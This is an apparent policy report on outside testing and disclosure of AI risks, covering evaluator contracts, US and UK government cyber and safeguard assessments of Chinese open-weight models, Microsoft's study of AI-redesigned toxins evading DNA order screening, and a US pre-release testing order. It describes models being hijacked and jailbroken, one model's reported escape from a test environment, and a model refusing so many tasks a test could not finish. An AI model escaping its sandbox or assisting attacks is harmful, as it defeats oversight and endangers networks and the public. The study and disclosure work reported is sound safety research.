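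A developer doesn't need a veto over publication to correct mistakes or protect its secrets, provided it has a week or two to comment and may redact defined kinds of information. SecureBio already works on roughly these terms, and it published the record on DNA screening but not the method. A longer delay would make sense while the developer repairs a weakness, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws, provided the delay has an end.

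The argument for guaranteeing a right to publish is mostly about bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. An evaluator that insists on publishing may not get access to a company's next model, and the company doesn't have to disclose the reason. Evaluators can also soften their reports without anyone asking them to.

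A right to notify a government would harm developers less than a right to publish, because officials can receive a full report without the public or competitors seeing it. It would be most valuable when a model has a dangerous capability that other companies' models will soon share, since the agencies that need to prepare may have no other way to learn of it. Developers could reasonably object that officials may act on a finding before they understand it, as they arguably did with Fable 5. Giving the developer the same report at the same time would reduce but not remove that risk.

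People inside the companies may also have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working closely with independent safety organisations. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators who depend on staff to explain a company's systems would learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

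A contract can't fix unequal bargaining power by itself, because a developer that dislikes a publication clause can choose an evaluator who doesn't ask for one. This would be harder if enough evaluators adopted the same terms, which is presumably one purpose of AEF-1. But large consulting firms can also do the work, and the accord leaves companies free to hire them. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois's audit law is one attempt to require them.

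## US and UK government tests of Chinese open-weight models

METR and SecureBio need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but anyone can test an open-weight model without it. Testers who have signed no agreement with the developer can also publish all their findings. CAISI has tested Chinese models this way for a series of reports, and UK AISI joined it for one of them in July 2026.

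### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved 20% to 80% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, but its lead in science and mathematics was small. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

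Part of the evaluation had little to do with dangerous capabilities. CAISI measured how closely the models followed the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and what they cost to run. It found GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, at similar performance, but GPT-5-mini is relatively small and V3.1 is huge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". When CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, it again tested for censorship and also counted downloads.

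### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. CAISI finished testing on 8 July and released its findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

The cyber part of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) relies mainly on two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, the model gets a copy of Chrome's engine for running web programs with one known flaw, along with the fix for that flaw. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws, and the score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches. The second test, CTF-Archive, is a collection of 285 difficult security puzzles. CAISI also tested the model on software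 engineering, science and mathematics.

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

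For these tests, CAISI turned off the American models' external filters but not their trained refusals. GLM-5.2 almost matches the American models on science and mathematics tests that have become too easy to show differences between the models, but it is well behind at building attacks.

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a statistical method from the study of human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

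p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it about 91% of the time.

By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on its own short cyber tasks, so the two governments found the same gap using different tests. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own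 private software engineering test.

The safeguard results depended on how a request was worded. CAISI asked 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, such as how to sabotage a system, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so they are weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

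GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, refusing none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Those tasks may have been closer to ExploitBench than to CAISI's openly malicious questions.

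None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, but when CAISI developed new attacks, it hijacked GLM-5.2 sooner than the American models.

CAISI stated two main limits of its tests. It tested only what a user can achieve with prompts, but anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so its figures are a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model. It also did not test Z.ai's own service, which may behave differently.

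### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not explain those specifics or say where the model ran. If it ran on Moonshot's servers, the company could have logged the tests.

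The most realistic test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The evaluators give the model a foothold in the network and tell it to steal data. The model must explore the network, break into a web application, steal passwords and use them to move from computer to computer. Later it has to analyse unfamiliar programs and tamper with the system that builds the company's software before it can take the data. The 32 steps are checkpoints along this route, and TechInformed points out that the later ones take longer and need more specialised knowledge. Each model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

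| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

(Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the exact ExploitBench scores.)

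Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two best American models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

This conclusion is limited because the simulated network has a route to the data that was put there deliberately and no defenders watching it. Models are also not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for the other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

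Shen noticed that the institutes also did not name the American models in the comparison. CAISI had named the American models in its GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, when the best score on ExploitBench was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. The new group's average of 76.2% suggests that it contained stronger models. Z.ai later reported a score of 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 may well have been among them. The test had probably changed a little too, because GLM-5.2's score had risen by three points.

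Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 also broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to get into other companies' websites. The joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, does not mention an escape. The escape may have happened in later tests, since UK AISI had planned to examine the model more fully once the weights were released.

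### Contact with the developers

Neither assessment mentions telling the developer before publication or includes a developer's reply, and no public reply from Z.ai or Moonshot is known. Z.ai also did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's test. CAISI printed some of Z.ai's published claims about GLM-5.2 beside its own comments, but this did not give the company a chance to respond to the findings.

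CAISI had no evident duty to contact Z.ai, because it downloaded the weights from a public website and is not known to have signed any agreement with the company. With early notice, Z.ai could still have corrected any mistakes in the report and strengthened the safeguards on its own service.

Advance notice would have been more useful to Moonshot, which still controlled Kimi K3's weights. If the institutes told the company nothing before publishing, it had four days to consider the results before the planned release.

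### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For that reason, the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Hong Kong's The Standard that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench (The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*).

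CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. The US government put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks.

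Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published a further evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a test of open weights can go out of date. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. In principle, anyone with GLM-5.2's weights and enough skill, data and computing power could have made similar improvements. CAISI's July scores therefore describe the model as Z.ai released it, and a modified copy could be much more dangerous.

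### What publication can still achieve

Defenders can use a finding even though nobody can recall the weights, but UK AISI measured only four to seven months of warning, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI also reported that a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was much less successful. Hospitals and small companies therefore have reason to fix their basic security soon, and Kimi K3's result shows that poorly defended networks are most at risk.

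But many defenders are slow. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Attackers can also learn from the reports which free model is best at building attacks and will not refuse. The reports contain no jailbreaks or attack code, though, and criminals who can run these models could find out the same things themselves. Hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to research by the security firm CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson. The warning probably helps defenders more than attackers, who would learn of a popular free model anyway.

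Companies choosing a model can also use the reports. A company that wants an agent to read its email should know how easily a malicious message could hijack the agent, and Z.ai published no results on this for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the model without extra filters, as customers would run it on their own computers, so these customers can learn from its report that they will have to add their own protection against misuse.

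These results help only buyers who know which model they are using. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company may buy a product without knowing that it contains GLM-5.2. The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, so a good score from CAISI isn't enough to show that a model is safe to use.

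Publishing test results has had less visible influence on releases. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the joint assessment, and nothing suggests that the findings changed its plans. The main finding was that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, which gave Moonshot little reason to wait. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 after its own tests, a month before CAISI published anything about that model.

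By November, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Tencent had reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and Alibaba had released its latest flagship without weights. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Chinese developers have much stronger reasons to respond to their own government than to American and British findings. Those findings may have contributed to the proposal, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

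A government has to publish its assessment early if it wants to influence a release. The think tank CNAS has called for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days and covered only cyber tasks. CAISI needed 22 days for its broader assessment of GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish it. A 72-hour report would probably have to cover even less than the Kimi K3 assessment, and it would come too late to stop a developer from releasing its weights on the first day.

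### American models and the charge of national competition

CAISI does publish some results for American models. For comparison, its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 included results for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had restricted access to that model, and for the safeguards of released Claude and GPT models. But the results of tests that CAISI runs for American companies before release often stay private, and it was Anthropic that disclosed CAISI's retest of Fable 5's safeguards.

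UK AISI has been fairly open about released American models. It has said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. But it kept some results on open-weight models to itself. It had been measuring the gap between open and closed models internally since 2025, but published its first analysis of that gap only in July 2026.

Two ordinary reasons explain much of the difference in treatment. An American company hands over an unreleased model voluntarily and could stop doing so if officials published its secrets. It can also fix what they find, so it makes sense to tell it first. Neither reason applied to GLM-5.2. The treatment of Kimi K3 is harder to explain this way, because Moonshot could still have improved the safeguards or withheld the weights. If the institutes gave Moonshot no notice, they treated it worse than CAISI would presumably treat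 an American company with a model at the same stage. The harm was small, since they published scores but no way to get past the safeguards.

Critics believe competition with China motivates such work. Introducing the CNAS report, the editors of the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 argued that American warnings about Chinese AI are ultimately a way to lobby for suppressing China. CAISI has given critics some grounds for suspicion, since Lutnick's comments in 2025 sounded like advertising for American companies and the price comparison was selective. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap between the two countries was widening. In response, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index that showed a fairly constant gap. UK AISI later estimated that the same model was only five months behind on short cyber tasks.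 The two estimates may differ because CAISI's also covered science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

The July 2026 assessments are more balanced than that history suggests. CAISI said GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well and called it the best open-weight model of its time. Shen wrote that the Kimi K3 results challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. An institute that mainly wanted to frighten officials would have published something more alarming, but the same results might have suited one that wanted to promote American products.

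Outsiders can also check much of this work. ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and the model's weights are all public, so Z.ai or an independent laboratory could repeat the cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and publish any errors they found. They could not repeat tests that use CAISI's private biological questions, or tests of an American model whose filters only the developer can switch off. The data would be valuable even if CAISI's motives were entirely political, because Z.ai had published no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2. It did publish cyber results for GLM-5.3, perhaps because outsiders had begun to measure cyber capabilities, or because the results were good.

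The measurements seem to have little effect on American policy. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind over the past year, while people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up or might win. Publishing dedicated reports on released American models, with the same tests of hijacking and safeguards, would be the simplest way to answer the charge of bias, and would also help the models' many customers.

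CAISI may soon find it harder to test Chinese models in this way. If more companies follow Alibaba and keep their best weights private, CAISI will have to test those models through the developers' own services, where the developers can watch the tests and close CAISI's accounts.

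## Protein design tools and the screening of DNA orders

Once an open-weight model is in circulation, its developer can do little about a dangerous finding. In 2023 a team led by Microsoft made such a finding about freely available AI tools that design proteins. The team reported it to the companies that make DNA to order, which could fix their own screening and did so before the problem became public. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues described the work in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

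### What the screening software missed

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order determines its shape, which largely determines what it does. A laboratory that wants to make a newly designed protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a supplier. Suppliers check who the customer is and screen the order with software that looks for similarities to the known sequences of toxins and pathogens. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, explained on a Microsoft Research podcast that AI design tools weaken this screening because they can produce proteins unlike anything in nature, so a sequence may be dangerous without resembling a known danger.

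Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, on a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used open-source tools to generate thousands of rewritten versions of the toxin ricin, which existed only as sequences on a computer. Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), tested whether their software would detect them. Up to 100% went undetected, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that the software caught almost none of 10,000 variants of a toxin (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

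The full study covered 62 toxins under export controls or similar restrictions and 10 viral proteins. The team generated about 76,000 variants of these 72 proteins and tested them on four suppliers' screening systems. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Results varied widely between systems, and Wittmann said some flagged barely any of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

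After the software makers updated their products, average detection of the variants rated more likely to work rose to 97%, according to the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. Some products fell below that average. The figure also excludes variants that the team's computer predictions rated less likely to work, and those predictions could be wrong. The team did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory, so the study could not show how many of the variants would have been toxic.

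### Who heard about it, and when

The finding reached people in stages over two years:

1. **October 2023.** Microsoft approached the heads of DNA suppliers, including Twist, and asked them to test the ricin variants.
2. **The same autumn.** Horvitz and Wittmann shared their paper with a few trusted contacts, some of them in the US government. Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, came to the workshop with a copy and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."
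3. **The following months.** Suppliers, software makers and biosecurity specialists worked in confidence on updates and on the larger set of tests.
4. **July 2024.** The team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Members learned of the weakness and the fix together, and where to get the updated software.
5. **December 2024.** The public preprint appeared, without many of the sensitive details.
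6. **October 2025.** Science published a fuller version, and a nonprofit took charge of the most hazardous data.

The industry as a whole therefore waited about nine months to be told of the weakness, and the public waited 14. Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had an initial fix within a week or two, and that the team then spent a year and a half or more working out what it could publish. Suppliers that used other software were presumably exposed until July 2024. Telling them sooner would have revealed the weakness to dozens of companies before anyone knew whether the ricin fix worked for other proteins.

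According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team chose whom to include by asking whether a person had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. It also consulted Microsoft's security staff and modelled its response on the emergency teams that handle software flaws, so in effect it ran a coordinated disclosure.

No known law required Microsoft to report the finding or forbade it from doing so. The design tools were open source, so the team could use them without permission, but it needed the suppliers' cooperation to test their screening. The suppliers had good reason to welcome the report, because a supplier can close such a gap without giving up any of its product's useful features, whereas an AI developer that blocks a jailbreak may have to make its model less helpful. Diggans recalled feeling "gratitude and excitement", while Rich Barton-Cooper got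 an automated reply from xAI.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that suppliers have adopted the updates globally, but gives no figures.

### Why the fix was not up to the tools' developers

The team had combined several tools, and other people had copies of all of them. If one developer had added a safeguard, a user could have kept the old version or switched to another tool. Users may also be able to undo a safeguard. The makers of Evo, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left harmful viral data out of its training, but users could put it back by training the model further, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that only a handful of biological design tools have any such safeguards.

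Deciding what a design tool should refuse to do is also hard. Wittmann compared it with an image generator, whose owner can look at a picture and decide that the model should not have made it. Such a judgment is less obvious from a protein sequence, and the same ability can be used for medicine or misuse. Wittmann therefore wants most safeguards to cover the whole process of turning a design into a physical product. The nonprofit NTI has nevertheless developed a way to screen what users enter into protein design tools (NTI's *Risky Business*). This would suit hosted services better than tools that people run on their own machines.

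A design does no harm until someone makes it, and most people who want to make one need a DNA supplier. A single improvement in screening therefore helps against many design tools at once, including those whose developers nobody has contacted, which is an advantage over reporting to developers one by one. This advantage depends on suppliers screening their orders.

Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that most screening of DNA orders is still voluntary and that standards vary between suppliers. Some laboratories can avoid suppliers by making DNA on their own benchtop machines. A Senate bill introduced in 2026 by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, S. 3741, would make screening compulsory in the United States, with checks on whether suppliers comply. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also calls for suppliers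 to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a dangerous sequence that the screening software missed.

The tools' developers still matter to screening because they are the first to know what a new tool can do. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, wants a channel for developers to warn screening companies before publishing a new tool. Without one, the companies learn about the tool when everyone else does.

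### Tiered access to the hazardous data

The data still posed a risk after the software update, because some suppliers might not have installed it and the tests had recorded which variants still got through. But Science rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for other researchers to reproduce the work. Some officials and biosecurity experts told the team that it should never share such information, while others said that nobody could build defences without it.

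An earlier team had faced a similar choice after an AI tool proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents and new ones that might be deadlier. The team published a warning but withheld the structures, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Withholding the data protects the public, but it also prevents other scientists from checking the result or using it to improve defences.

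Horvitz's team instead gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, which sorts it into three tiers. Alexanian described them in order of how much they might help someone who wanted to do harm: the rewritten sequences, the sequences together with the screening results, and the software that produced them. Applicants for access give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them respond.

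The arrangement is meant to last. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for it, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. IBBIS can release material that is no longer dangerous. Horvitz says no scientific publication had used such a system before.

This arrangement gives outsiders much better access than the confidentiality agreements in AI companies' biology bounties do. Legitimate researchers can ask for the full data, and Microsoft, which led the study, does not decide who gets them. But critics of the study also have to apply to IBBIS, which isn't entirely detached, since Microsoft funds the programme and IBBIS's Alexanian helped write the study.

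Authors can also hold back too much, judging by the changes between the preprint and the final paper. Alexanian said the team restored a lot of information in the final paper after asking what a malicious reader would gain from each item beyond what was already public. People who had read vaguer papers about AI and biosecurity found the concrete data more convincing.

### Criticisms and laboratory tests

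The study's most important gap is its lack of laboratory work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but pointed out that the study did not address whether anyone could make the proteins. Producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told NPR that laboratory tests would be a useful reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out.

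In a later experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using harmless proteins as stand-ins. The results suggest that the tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the updated software while keeping it functional. This makes the original weakness look somewhat less dangerous and the repair more reliable. However, harmless proteins may not behave like toxins, and several researchers, including Horvitz and Diggans, worked on both this study and the first.

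Fudzilla reported that Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, called Microsoft's test "weak" and said the updated software still fails a lot. Cohen also doubts that checking DNA orders can work as the main barrier. IDT's Adam Clore, who co-wrote the study, considers DNA synthesis the most practical place for a barrier. Cohen has a point about the 97%, because someone with thousands of variants needs only one to get through. But that person would not know which variants work without making them, and every flagged order could draw attention to the customer.

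A commentary for Science Media Centre Spain cites the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that such defences are weak, since they seem to depend on attackers not seeing the details. That is partly true. The restricted material includes a record of what the defences miss, and secrecy will not stop a skilled team from repeating the work with open-source tools. The restrictions mainly stop less skilled people from getting the results ready-made.

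Diggans says that Twist has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That figure excludes any dangerous orders that went unnoticed, but it suggests that few people try to place them.

### Research and releases in 2026

In July 2026 the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether a customer could avoid detection by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through the four updated products. Two reliably detected the dangerous designs from fragments of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), well below the 200 specified in a 2024 US government framework. Of the other two, one missed too many and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

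The test was easier than it sounds, because the team used only designs that at least three of the four products had already caught as complete sequences. It therefore doesn't show how the software would handle fragments of the designs that most products had missed. The team also warns that similarity-based screening will fail if AI tools become able to make working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does could replace this kind of screening, but none is ready for use. The team again placed its data with IBBIS.

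No unrelated team is known to have used the IBBIS system for a finding about a biological AI model in 2026. Other organisations have restricted the AI tools themselves. In April OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, and limited it to "qualified customers" (Ostrovsky, 2026, *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, Time). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out how developers could control access more generally. Developers have to put such limits in place before anyone can download the model.

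Biohub, a research organisation, took a more open approach in May and made new protein models freely available. On its own platform, users who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences must apply, and a review may take up to 30 days (Biohub's *Request for Research Access*). Biohub says its models designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that these worked in the laboratory despite having little similarity to anything in public databases. These proteins are an early example of working designs that would be hard to judge by similarity screening, although they were intended for medicine, and designing a new binder is a different task from disguising a toxin.

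General-purpose AI is improving at related tasks too. In a 2026 benchmark called ABC-Bench, AI agents outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included getting past DNA screening, according to *BioFirewall* (2026). Diggans had already suggested repeating the Microsoft team's study every six months, because the design tools it used were two years old by the time Science published it.

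## US pre-release testing and nuclear evaluations whose results stay secret

Microsoft's researchers themselves decided which of their data were too dangerous to publish. When a government agency runs or hosts a test, officials decide, and the law can back their decision with criminal penalties. Since June 2026 the United States has had a programme for testing advanced AI models before release, but it has published little about the programme beyond the executive order that created it.

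### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

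The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect important systems.

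The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does. The access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, but the order does not specify whom they bind or whether they cover test results. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but are not required to.

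The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because the government has other powers and used one of them, export controls, against Fable 5 that same month. A company that volunteers a model for testing therefore gives officials information that they could use to restrict it. The law firm Ropes & Gray says a voluntary programme can become a practical requirement once most large companies take part. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a compulsory NSA review, with penalties for companies that refuse, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

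### Why an intelligence agency's role matters

Until June, the government's main tester of AI models was CAISI, a civilian body that could publish its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued its tests and its work with other agencies.

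CAISI was publishing assessments of Chinese models by July, so the halt had either ended or did not apply to every model. The order makes the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult.

The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks and can test a model against weaknesses that no civilian tester has heard of. It also exploits software flaws to collect foreign intelligence, which could give it a reason to keep secret some of the flaws a model finds. Merve Hickok points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

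The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story that the Greek news site Enikos summarised. A senior American official confirmed the policy and said the government wanted to secure American systems first. UK AISI's director acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

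A period when only the US government has access to a model makes sense if officials use it to repair vulnerable systems. But UK AISI has published more about released American models than CAISI has, and a second government can catch the first one's mistakes. If UK AISI gets a model late or not at all, the public may lose the only government results it was likely to see on that model.

### GOLD EAGLE

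Third, the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. It is meant to prevent duplicate searches, confirm the flaws people find, and help release patches in order of urgency. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE and described it as a way to receive and patch flaws faster than ever before.

GOLD EAGLE handles the flaws that AI models find in other software. The order does not direct it to accept reports about the models themselves, such as a jailbreak or an unexpected ability to design weapons. If a researcher had brought it Amazon's finding about Fable 5, GOLD EAGLE could have used the list of software flaws, but the bypass that produced the list would have been outside its stated role.

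GOLD EAGLE is also smaller than the White House first suggested. The July plans combined a new AI-assisted platform with VINCE, the case system CERT/CC already runs, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). By September, Faegre Drinker described GOLD EAGLE as relying on VINCE instead of the broader system. Critics doubted that CERT/CC could handle the number of reports AI would generate, and worried that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract spies. CERT/CC also receives jailbreak reports from the FLARE-AI form through VINCE, so a surge in software flaw reports could delay those too.

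Companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE appear to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for legal protection. Congress let that protection lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. The White House did not name any participating companies or publish their terms of participation.

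### The framework that only participants have seen

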